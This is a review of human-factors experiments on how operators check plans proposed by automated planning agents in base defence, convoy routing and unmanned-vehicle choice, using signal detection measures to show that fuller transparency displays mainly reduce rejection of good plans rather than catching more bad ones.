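# Human checking of plans proposed by automated planners: experiments in defence, air traffic control and aircraft diversion

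## What checking a proposed plan involves and how it is measured

Human checking of machine-made plans is a safety arrangement in which software proposes a course of action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. The software, called the planning agent, may follow fixed rules, run an optimisation or use machine learning. It might propose how a team of robots should defend a military base, which unmanned vehicle to send on a search, what turn will keep two aircraft apart, or where an airliner should land when it cannot reach its destination. The person, called the operator, can accept the proposal, reject it or change it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested how well operators check such plans, mostly in simulated tasks.

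Institutions favour having a person check plans because it leaves someone in charge who can answer for the outcome. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. But this authority protects people only if the operator can tell a bad plan from a good one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers have a real capacity to intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. They warn that giving people responsibility without these means can create an "illusion of human control".

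An operator's formal authority to override a system can also be weaker in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may refrain from overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automatic, even if a person formally made it.

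### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

If every plan is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is right | Hit | Disuse |
| Plan is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who defined misuse as relying too much on automation of any kind and disuse as neglecting it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, applied these terms to the decision to accept or override a plan. Some defence papers call a hit "proper use", and misuse is often called overreliance.

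Chen and colleagues also listed a fifth outcome, "error", in which the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Many experiments rule this out because they have only two plans, one of which must be right. It can happen whenever operators write their own replacement, and a study that counts only rejections will record it as a success.

The share of decisions an operator gets right is a poor measure of checking, because operators who check very differently can get the same score. Suppose a planning agent is 75% reliable, meaning that three in four of its proposals are right. Over 100 plans, an operator who accepts everything scores 75% and lets through all 25 wrong plans. An operator who accepts 60 of the 75 right plans and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones also scores 75%, but lets through only 10 wrong plans and rejects 15 right ones. The problem gets worse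 as agents improve, since an operator who accepts every plan from a 95% reliable agent without looking scores 95%.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation prepared with the language model GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, so they made different mistakes. People who knew more about such puzzles tended to judge better, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed. The same scoring problem applies in a control room, although these were lay participants doing word puzzles.

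### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory is the standard way to deal with the problem. Psychologists first used it to study how people pick out a faint tone from background noise. In this theory, each proposed plan gives the operator some impression of how good it is. Right plans look better on average than wrong ones, but some wrong plans look fine and some right ones look odd. The operator accepts any plan that looks better than some cut-off.

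Signal detection theory describes the operator's judgement with two separate measures. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart right and wrong plans look to the operator, regardless of any general leaning towards accepting or rejecting them. Bias, written c, is where the operator's cut-off lies relative to the neutral point halfway between the two groups. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard separating the two as the theory's main contribution to psychology, because the hit rate or the proportion of correct answers alone mixes them together.

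Both measures need only two numbers. The hit rate is the share of right plans that the operator accepts, and the misuse rate is the share of wrong plans that the operator accepts. (The correct rejection rate is whatever remains when one subtracts the misuse rate from 100%.) The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(misuse rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(misuse rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell right plans from wrong ones, and higher values mean the operator distinguishes them better. A c of 0 means the operator leans neither towards accepting plans nor towards rejecting them, and a negative c means the operator leans towards accepting them.

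An operator who accepts 90% of right plans and 35% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.67 and a c of about −0.45, because z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(35%) is about −0.39. This operator tells right plans from wrong ones fairly well and leans towards accepting plans.

If a change to the display raises hits to 95% and leaves misuse at 35%, d′ rises to about 2.03 and c becomes about −0.63. Sensitivity has improved appreciably, but the operator catches exactly as many bad plans as before. All of the gain comes from rejecting fewer good ones. The increase looks large partly because z stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.36 to d′, while going from 50% to 55% would add only 0.13.

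A d′ of 2.03 would also result if hits stayed at 90% and misuse fell to about 23%. That result is much better for anyone who wants approval to work as a safeguard, but d′ alone cannot distinguish the two cases. So a study that reports improved sensitivity leaves out something important unless it also gives the misuse rate or the correct rejection rate.

If an operator accepts every right plan, z(100%) is infinite and the formula for d′ fails, so researchers move extreme rates slightly inwards. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, replaced a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of plans of that kind. With this correction, an operator who accepts all of 75 right plans and 25 wrong ones gets a d′ of about 0.4 instead of 0, only because the two groups differ in size. Small values of d′ from short experiments are therefore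 somewhat suspect.

The formulas also assume that operators' impressions of right and wrong plans follow bell curves of equal width. If they do not, d′ will vary with the operator's leaning towards accepting or rejecting plans. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers alone.

The sign of c also means different things in different papers. Some recent work on AI oversight, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), counts a caught error as a hit, so a negative c there means a leaning towards rejecting, whereas in this report it means a leaning towards accepting.

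### How much leaning towards yes is too much?

A negative c is not a fault in itself. If most proposals are right, a doubtful-looking one is still probably right, and a sensible operator gives it some benefit of the doubt. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formula for the best cut-off. Translated to plans, an operator should reject a proposal when its appearance is more typical of wrong plans than of right ones by at least this factor:

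(share of right plans ÷ share of wrong plans) × (what is at stake in a right plan ÷ what is at stake in a wrong plan)

The stake in a right plan is the value of carrying it out plus the loss from rejecting it, and the stake in a wrong plan is the value of catching it plus the loss from letting it through.

With a 75% reliable agent and equal stakes, the factor is 3. For the operator in the example, with a d′ of 1.67, the best c is about −0.66, a stronger leaning towards yes than the operator's actual −0.45. Adopting that value would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point and misuse from 35% to about 43%. So an operator who tries to be correct as often as possible will accept more bad plans than one who is a little too suspicious.

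The calculation also depends on the stakes. If a wrong plan matters three times as much as a right one, the factor drops to 1 and the operator should favour neither accepting nor rejecting. If it matters more than that, the operator should favour rejecting. The stakes in base defence and air traffic control are clearly unequal, but experimenters seldom quantify them, and without those figures nobody can judge whether a given c was reasonable.

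### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows a recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. Approving a bad plan is usually an error of commission.

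In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings suggested by AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

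A negative c does not by itself show automation bias, because an operator who checks carefully and knows the agent to be reliable will also lean towards accepting its plans. High misuse can come from a lax cut-off or from a display that makes good and bad plans look alike, and the two call for different remedies. Telling people to be more sceptical makes their cut-off stricter, but it does not help them tell good plans from bad ones, and it leads them to reject some good plans.

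People do not always defer to AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including diagnoses of skin lesions, judgements of news headlines and predictions of rearrest. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people switched to it only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Overall, they tended to ignore advice and did not distinguish good advice from bad well enough to compensate.

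None of those tasks involved a plan, and the figures come from people who had already formed their own answer. An operator who receives a finished plan often has no answer of their own, and working one out may take longer than the situation allows. People might therefore defer more when checking plans, although these figures do not show it. Air traffic controllers may be an exception because they usually have a solution in mind.

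### Showing the operator more

If operators approve bad plans because they cannot see what is wrong with them, the natural remedy is to show them more of how the agent arrived at the plan. Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model divides what a display can show into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's aims and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

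Suppose an agent proposes sending an unmanned vehicle to search a stretch of coast, although another vehicle is closer. At level 1, the operator sees the chosen vehicle and its route on a map, and may well think the agent has made a mistake. Level 2 information explains that the closer vehicle lacks the equipment for the task. Level 3 information gives the expected arrival time and the chance of success. An operator who knows that the closer vehicle was refitted with that equipment yesterday could only suspect a mistake from level 1 information, but can see from the level 2 explanation that the plan rests on a false premise.

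The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might manage with only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. They also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, because the operator has to read it.

A display that reveals more about an unreliable agent should lower people's trust in that agent. Chen and colleagues describe the aim as raising both acceptance of right plans (hits) and rejection of wrong ones. Transparent displays should therefore be tested on both measures, since a rise in hits alone does not meet that aim.

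### Who knows which plan was right?

Every measure described so far depends on someone knowing which plans were right. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the right answers in advance. Tatasciore and colleagues had participants choose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Each mission had fixed weights for the three, such as 80%, 10% and 10%, so one vehicle was always better by calculation. The agent's bad advice came from leaving out a relevant factor, such as rain on the route, or getting its effect wrong. In some trials the agent made such a mistake but still picked the better vehicle, so participants could not simply reject a plan whenever they spotted a mistake. These plans counted as right despite the faulty reasoning.

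Real plans rarely have a known correct answer to be checked against. Outcomes depend partly on chance, so they don't reliably show whether a plan was sound. Aims also conflict. When a flight diverts, the airport with the longer runway may have worse weather or be farther away, and two experienced pilots may choose differently without either being wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) faced a similar difficulty in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* when they applied signal detection theory to unfair decisions, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before errors can be counted. For plans, the standard might be the verdict of a panel of experts or the result of a simulation, and the same rejection could count as disuse under one standard and as a correct rejection under another.

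The laboratory task also differs from work in the field. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that experts often supervise a system as it runs, frequently while doing other work, and step in when something seems wrong, rather than accepting or rejecting separate plans.

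## Base defence: choosing between two plans for a team of robots

Several experiments on plan checking grew out of IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a US Department of Defense project on how one person could direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. "UxV" covers unmanned vehicles of any kind. The project borrowed the idea of a playbook from American football. The operator picks a ready-made plan, as a team calls a play, instead of steering each vehicle, and a planning agent recommends which plan to pick.

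### One mission, step by step

Participants in the two main IMPACT experiments had six vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and on the water. Each mission began with a message from a simulated commander stating the commander's goals (the "commander's intent"). The planning agent then recommended one plan (plan A) and offered a fallback (plan B). The participant chose between them after considering the commander's intent and the limits of each vehicle.

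Plan B was the right choice in three of every eight missions, because the participant had information that the agent lacked, either an update to the commander's intent or new intelligence.

Suppose the commander wants a suspicious boat identified as fast as possible. The agent recommends the aircraft that can get there first as plan A, and lists a slower surface vessel as plan B. Then a message arrives that low cloud has settled over the bay. The agent calculated correctly from the facts it had, but the cloud would hide the boat from the aircraft, so B is now the better plan. A participant who reads the message but forgets about it when choosing will accept A.

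Participants had to notice that the agent was using old or incomplete facts, not calculate better than it did. This is probably the kind of check people are best placed to make. We can learn little from these experiments about how well people would check an agent that has all the facts but weighs them badly.

A participant who always accepted plan A would be right in five of the eight missions (62.5%), so any total score should be compared with that figure.

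### Adding reasons and predictions

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), every participant used three versions of the display, with eight missions on each. The basic version showed only the information in level 1 of the transparency model, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest included both of these plus predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

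Participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones when the display showed the reasoning than with the basic display. Both rates were highest when the display also showed predictions, although the clear difference was between the basic display and the other two.

The rise in correct rejections makes sense given how the agent went wrong. If the display lists the facts the agent used, an operator who has just read a message about cloud over the bay can see that cloud is missing.

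Performance improved with transparency, but workload and response time did not rise. In earlier research, better performance had come with higher workload and slower responses. It is less clear whether the same would hold for someone with other urgent jobs to do.

One weakness is that each participant saw only three wrong plans on each display. A participant's correct rejection rate for a display could therefore only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a single lucky guess could raise it by 33 percentage points. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of luck, but estimates of how reliably any one person catches errors remain imprecise.

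The results on trust don't quite fit the theory. The agent was wrong equally often on all three displays, but participants thought its decisions were more accurate when they could see its reasoning and predictions. Their trust in its ability to analyse information did not differ significantly between displays. A fuller display apparently made the agent look more competent while also helping people catch its mistakes. A different display might make an agent look much more competent but do little to help people catch its mistakes.

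### Adding uncertainty

The fullest display in the first experiment added predictions and uncertainty together, so nobody could tell which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, separated the two in a follow-up with 53 students, who again defended a base with a team of different vehicles. This time even the simplest display included the agent's reasoning. The next added predictions, and the last added uncertainty as well.

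Total correct choices rose with transparency (F(2,104) = 10.31). If the displays made no difference, a result at least this large would occur in fewer than one in ten thousand such experiments. The F value also implies that the display accounted for about a sixth of the variation in each participant's scores from one display to another, which is a worthwhile effect.

It is less certain that participants caught more wrong plans. An early account by the research team reports that hits and correct rejections were both significantly higher when the display showed uncertainty as well as reasoning than when it showed reasoning alone. A summary for NATO by Jessie Chen and other members of the team reports a significant effect for hits but none for correct rejections. The two accounts may be compatible, since a comparison of two displays can detect a difference that a test across all three misses.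 But the increase in hits seems more reliable, so some or even all of the dependable improvement may have come from participants rejecting fewer good plans. Later Australian experiments on choosing an unmanned vehicle examined correct rejections again.

Participants also took a few seconds longer with the fullest display than with the simplest, although they did not report a higher workload. The delay matters little when checking where to send a patrol, but it could be serious if a boat is already approaching the base.

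The students made the most correct choices when the display showed uncertainty, but they rated that version the least usable of the three. They gave the version with predictions but no uncertainty the highest ratings for both usability and trust in the agent's suggestions. A design team that asked operators which display they preferred would probably have picked one that led to fewer correct choices.

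### An agent that comments on the operator's choice

An agent can also respond to a plan that the operator has already chosen. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argues for extending the transparency model to teams in which information flows both ways between person and agent.

A smaller study tried a simple version of this, in which the participant chose a plan and the agent then criticised or complimented the choice. The tone changed how often participants agreed with the agent, but not how well they performed.

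That is roughly what one would expect if the comments moved people's cut-off without helping them tell good plans from bad ones. But one small study can't settle this, and a null result for performance is weak evidence of no effect.

### Convoy routes: when one more fact made things worse

The IMPACT results suggest that operators do better the more an agent shows them. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, got less clear-cut results from two experiments on convoy routes. Participants supervised three vehicles moving through a simulated city: a crewed ground vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. When the convoy neared a possible hazard, a planning agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the participant could accept it or keep to the original route.

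Each participant dealt with 18 proposals over three half-hour missions, and 12 of the proposals were right. The other six were wrong because the hazard had cleared or was never there, which participants could work out from command's messages. As in IMPACT, the task was to connect a message with a proposal, but these participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats, answer questions from command and ignore messages meant for other units. A message arrived about every 30 seconds.

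In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group saw only the proposed detour. Another also saw the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report.

People who saw the reason accepted an average of 1.14 of the six wrong proposals, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no reason. Adding the age of the report to the message raised the average to 2.65, undoing most of the benefit.

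In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. The agent's explanations were longer because they also covered each hazard and the weight the agent had given it. Wrong acceptances were now low in every group, at 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 out of six, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

The rejections of good proposals point to a different conclusion from those figures, which on their own suggest that a better map helps as much as an explanation. The table shows the average counts from both experiments as rates, with d′ and c calculated from those rates. The last two columns are rough because a group average hides differences between people.

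| What the participant saw | Misuse | Disuse | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hazards on the original route only* | | | | |
| Proposal alone | 54% | 7% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Proposal and reason | 19% | 9% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Proposal, reason and age of report | 44% | 6% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| *Hazards on both routes* | | | | |
| Proposal alone | 17% | 31% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Proposal and reason | 15% | 32% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
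| Proposal, reason and age of report | 25% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

For people who saw the proposal alone, the richer map cut misuse from 54% to 17%, but disuse rose from 7% to 31% and sensitivity barely changed. They became more suspicious but not much better at judging. By contrast, giving the reason in the first experiment cut misuse by nearly two thirds while disuse hardly changed, so people were telling good detours from bad ones more accurately.

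Wright and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants were suspicious because the second experiment gave them two pieces of information about the detour and only one about the original route. They therefore had more grounds for objecting to the detour. The researchers caution that the low number of wrong acceptances is not very informative by itself, and that the two experiments are not a fair comparison of more information with less.

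The suspicion also did little to raise total scores. Accepting every detour without looking at the map would have earned 12 points out of 18. The three groups in the second experiment averaged between 13.2 and 13.4. In the first experiment, the group that saw the reason averaged 15.7.

### Was it complacency?

Wright and colleagues treat wrong acceptances as a sign of complacency, meaning that the participant went along with the agent without checking. They conclude that giving the reason countered complacency when participants knew little about the routes, and that adding detail about timing brought it back. They may be right, but the results could have other explanations.

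Some of the 54% misuse in the first experiment, where participants accepted a wrong detour, may have been sensible caution. The experimenters had told participants that the proposed path was at least as safe as the original one, so a needless detour would do little harm, while refusing a necessary one could mean driving on towards a bomb. An operator in that position ought to lean towards accepting. But caution can't explain all of the misuse, because the group that saw the reason had the same instructions and accepted far fewer wrong detours.

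Because two proposals in three were right, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1.4 would be about −0.5, a lean towards accepting, even if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a proposal were equally serious. By this standard, people who saw only the proposal accepted too readily in the first experiment and were too suspicious in the second.

The effect of the report's age is also hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they told participants what the time meant but not how to use it. A participant might reasonably treat an hour-old report as good evidence, even though command had since said that the road was clear. In that case the problem would be an ambiguous fact that seemed to support the agent, and the amount of information would matter little. The extra fact did not hurt everyone. Of the twelve people in the first experiment who got all 18 decisions right, six were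 in the group that saw the report's age.

In the first experiment, the three groups took between 7.5 and 8.1 seconds on average to decide. The differences were not significant, so decision times did little to distinguish inattention from misjudgement. In the second experiment, people took about 11 to 12.5 seconds, presumably because they had more to read and compare.

This makes the conflict with the IMPACT experiments smaller than it first appears. Predictions and uncertainty about a plan are directly relevant to choosing between A and B, whereas the age of a report is relevant only if the operator knows how to use it. The convoy participants also had less attention to spare for working that out. None of the experiments varied these factors separately, so it is still a guess that relevance matters more than quantity, though I think it is a better guess than either "more information is better"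 or "more information is worse".

In the first experiment of the convoy study, participants who saw the reason alone made the fewest wrong acceptances, but they rated the agent as less usable than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it significantly less than the group that saw the age of the report. Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants were looking at the proposals more critically. In the first IMPACT experiment, by contrast, trust and performance rose together. Trust ratings are therefore poor evidence of how well operators are checking.

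People also differed in how much they gained from an explanation. In the first convoy experiment, among participants given only the reason, those who did well on a test of mentally rotating cubes scored higher than those who did badly. In the other groups, they scored about the same. In the second experiment, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong proposals, although working memory explained only about 8% of the variation. A questionnaire on attitudes to automation predicted correct rejections in the second experiment but not in the first. These findings should be treated as tentative because each group had 20 people.

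### From students to operators

The follow-up IMPACT experiment used students, and the convoy participants came from a university recruitment pool, with an average age of about 21. Across the two convoy experiments, five people fell asleep during their session and had to be replaced. That would probably happen less often among people defending a real base. Trained operators would also know the vehicles better and care more about the result. But they might have habits that students lack, such as trusting a system because it has worked well for months, so they would not necessarily score higher on every measure.

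The error rates are just as artificial. The agent was wrong in three out of eight missions in IMPACT and one out of three proposals on the convoy. Experimenters need frequent errors because, if an agent were wrong only once in a hundred missions, most participants in a 24-mission experiment would never see a wrong plan. But frequent errors also keep people alert. Wright and colleagues note that consistently reliable systems encourage too much trust, as do inexperience and high workload. Since each experiment kept its error rate fixed, none can show how far the share of wrong plans that people reject would fall as the agent improved.

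The errors were also mostly of one kind, in which the agent lacked or had not used a fact that had been sent to the operator. The operator could correct these errors by remembering that fact. A real agent might misjudge a risk or pursue the wrong aim, with no message from command to reveal the error. Showing the agent's reasoning might help with those errors too, but the operator would then need to judge the reasoning itself.

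Finally, rejecting a plan was unusually easy. Participants didn't have to devise a replacement, whereas an operator offered only one plan would. In IMPACT, plan B was already on the screen, and it was right whenever plan A was wrong. In the convoy task, rejecting a detour meant staying on the existing route, and the simulation paused while the participant decided.

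## Choosing an unmanned vehicle: does showing the reasoning expose bad advice?

The IMPACT experiments did not establish whether a fuller display helps people catch wrong plans or mainly stops them rejecting right ones. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, studied the question with a simpler task that lets each participant make 120 to 200 choices, compared with 24 in the first IMPACT experiment.

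In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the defence agency DST Group, Bhaskara (2017) had already found that adding information sometimes made people's decisions worse. The review covered five early studies, including the IMPACT and convoy work. According to a later project outline, DST Group aimed to find out what type and amount of information works best and how to present it.

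### Two vehicles, three numbers

The participant sees a map with a search area and two unmanned vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has its scores for travel time, discoverability and fuel use shown beside it. Lower scores are better, and each mission gives every measure a percentage weight. The better vehicle is the one that scores lower on measures that together carry more than half of the total weight.

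Four environmental factors, such as rain or traffic, appear on the map as yellow symbols. A label shows which measure each factor affects and by how much, but a factor matters only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's route. The planning agent adjusts the scores for these factors, recommends one vehicle as plan A and lists the other as plan B. Participants have between 24 and 60 seconds to choose, depending on the experiment. They then find out whether they chose correctly, which few operators in the field would learn so quickly.

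### A mission in which the agent misses the rain

Suppose the participant must choose between an aircraft and a boat. There is rain on the aircraft's route, and a current on the boat's route will make the boat burn more fuel. The other two factors on the map are not on either route, so the participant can ignore them.

| | Weight | Aircraft | Boat | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (minutes) | 40% | 20 + 10 for rain = 30 | 25 | Boat |
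| Discoverability | 40% | 60 | 45 | Boat |
| Fuel | 20% | 46 | 42 + 8 for current = 50 | Aircraft |

The boat is better on measures worth 80% of the weight, so it is the right choice. But if the agent leaves out the rain, it estimates the aircraft's travel time at 20 minutes, compared with 25 for the boat. The aircraft is then better on travel time and fuel, which together are worth 60% of the weight, so the agent recommends it.

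With low transparency, the display adds only a table of the three weights, with taller rows for larger weights. The participant can see that the agent correctly treats travel time and discoverability as equally important. The table shows no sign of a mistake, so the participant can catch it only by solving the mission from the map.

With high transparency, the table also labels the aircraft "better" on travel time and fuel and "poorer" on discoverability. Three bar charts show the agent's adjusted scores. In the fuel chart, the boat's bar has the symbol for the current above it, with the 8 units the agent added. In the travel-time chart, the aircraft's bar is at 20 minutes, with a green border marking it as the winner and no rain symbol above it.

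The only sign of the mistake is therefore that the chart leaves out the rain. A participant who compares the chart with the map will notice this, add the 10 minutes and choose the boat, but one who reads only the chart will see a tidy calculation that leads to the recommended vehicle.

The agent can also include a factor but get its size wrong. If it added 4 minutes for the rain instead of 10, the aircraft would still appear faster, at 24 minutes against 25. The chart would now include the rain symbol, so to catch the error the participant would have to notice that the chart and the map give different numbers.

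The high-transparency display lets participants inspect the agent's calculation, but it also means they don't have to do the calculation themselves. Skipping it is helpful when the agent is right but risky when the agent is wrong.

### Mistakes that do not matter

Some missions are decoys, in which the agent makes a mistake but still recommends the better vehicle. For example, if the agent misses the same rain when fuel carries 80% of the weight and the other measures carry 10% each, it credits the aircraft with 90% of the weight instead of the correct 80%, but the aircraft is the better choice either way.

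Because of the decoys, participants have to consider whether a mistake changes the answer. People checking real plans have to do the same, since a plan can contain an error and still be the best one available.

However, there were too few decoys, or harmless mistakes, to defeat the cruder approach of rejecting every plan that contained a mistake. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the agent was right on 75 of every 100 missions and made a harmless mistake on about a tenth of those. Someone who took this approach and spotted every mistake would have accepted about 90% of the right plans and rejected all of the wrong ones. These rates are a useful benchmark for participants' actual performance.

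### Fewer good plans rejected, no more bad plans caught

Each participant in the 2024 experiment completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high. The table gives the averages for the 64 participants who saw no separate rating of the agent's confidence.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
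| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Over 100 missions with low transparency, a typical participant would reject about 11 right plans and accept about 7 wrong ones. With high transparency, they would reject about 7 right plans and still accept about 7 wrong ones. Total errors would fall by nearly a quarter, almost entirely because fewer right plans were rejected.

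With high transparency, participants accepted about as many right plans as the cruder approach would have, but they rejected only 73% of the wrong ones, while that approach would have rejected them all. They accepted the other wrong plans because they either missed the mistake or wrongly decided that it did not matter.

In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and others, published in 2021, showing people more of the agent's reasoning made them worse at checking its advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants who saw more of the reasoning leaned more towards accepting the advice, rejected fewer wrong recommendations and had lower sensitivity, meaning they were less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

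### When the agent is more or less reliable

People might look harder at an agent's reasoning if they know that the agent often makes mistakes. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 participants, who each completed 120 missions. Half worked with an agent that the researchers described as "only reasonably reliable" and half with one described as "highly reliable". Within each half, some people saw a medium-transparency display, which gave the agent's final scores for each vehicle. The others saw a high-transparency display, which also showed how the agent reached those scores.

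The agent's reliabilities were 65% and 90%, but Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as reliable only if both the agent's recommendation and its information were accurate. Decoys therefore counted against the agent, and its recommendations were right more often than these figures suggest.

Participants had to decide which vehicle to send and whether the agent's information was accurate. To score a hit, they had to accept a correct plan and also judge the agent's information correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether people accepted advice for good reasons, which matters when the operator's job is to verify that advice.

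With medium transparency, people scored far fewer hits with the less reliable agent than with the more reliable one. With high transparency, the difference between the two agents was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected people against disuse because they could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of by the agent's general record.

That conclusion is plausible, but the strict definition of a hit weakens it. Someone who accepted a right plan but missed a harmless mistake did not score a hit, although this is not disuse in the ordinary sense. The less reliable agent gave inaccurate information on 42 missions, compared with 12 for the more reliable one, so it probably produced more decoys. Disuse may therefore have appeared to fall partly because people judged the information better, while accepting much the same plans.

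Higher transparency did not visibly reduce misuse, meaning the acceptance of wrong plans. People using the more reliable agent rejected 65% of wrong plans when transparency was high and 67% when it was medium. People using the less reliable agent with high transparency rejected 76%. It seems that the more reliable agent's good record led people to check its plans less, and that showing them its reasoning did not make up for this.

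The evidence comparing the two agents is weaker than the evidence comparing the two displays. At most 12 of the 120 missions with the more reliable agent could have contained a wrong recommendation, so catching one more error raised a person's score by at least eight percentage points. Across both displays, the agent's reliability had no significant effect on correct rejections, and there was no clear evidence that its effect differed between the displays (p = 0.12).

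Even if reliability does make people less watchful, a better agent combined with a human check can still be safer overall. If an agent is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and people catch 65% of its bad plans, they miss three or four. If it is wrong in 30 cases and people catch 76%, they miss about seven.

Participants trusted the more reliable agent more, rating it 3.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. Transparency made no significant difference to trust. With high transparency, however, participants made correct decisions faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0, and reported a lower workload.

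### Six experiments pooled

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, which mainly tested whether people do better when they choose the level of transparency themselves. Both also compared fixed low and high transparency, using an agent that was right 80% of the time.

The results were weaker than the team expected. In the experiment with 73 students, high transparency raised hits from 88% to 92% and moved response bias (c) from −0.30 to −0.48, but sensitivity did not change significantly. Correct rejections were lowest with high transparency, although the differences could have been due to chance. In the experiment with 88 students, high transparency again raised hits and also made decisions faster, while correct rejections stayed about the same.

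The researchers then pooled both experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. Their method allowed for the true effect to differ between experiments and gave more weight to the more precise results. On average, high transparency:

- raised hits and sensitivity
- made correct decisions faster
- lowered reported workload
- raised ratings of trust and usability
- increased the leaning towards accepting
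- did not significantly change correct rejections

Wrong plans are rarer than correct ones, so each experiment measures performance on them less precisely. The pooled result for correct rejections is therefore more informative than a null result from any one experiment. High transparency could still have a small benefit or do a small harm, but if it had a large effect on catching bad advice in this task, six experiments would probably have revealed it.

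The pool is also narrow, because all six experiments came from one research group and used one kind of task. Any quirk of the display would affect them all. High transparency raised sensitivity in each of the four earlier experiments, so the pool does not appear to include the 2021 result in which sensitivity fell. Including it would have made the overall picture less favourable.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments from the wider literature in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Six of the experiments asked people to respond to an agent's proposals. The review found a general trend towards better performance with more transparency, without extra workload. But "better performance" often means more correct decisions overall, and the vehicle experiments show that people can improve on that measure while missing as many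 bad plans as before. Participants in 12 of the 17 experiments had no expertise in the work.

### How sensitivity can rise while misuse stays the same

Sensitivity (d′) can rise simply because people reject fewer good plans, as in the earlier worked example. In the vehicle task, a fuller display could raise it this way by helping people confirm that a good plan is good.

Suppose the agent in the invented mission had included the rain and recommended the boat. With low transparency, a participant might forget the rain, conclude that the aircraft was faster and reject a good plan. With high transparency, the chart would show the 10 minutes being added, and the participant would probably accept the plan. Because most of the agent's plans are right, the display has many opportunities to correct human mistakes of this kind.

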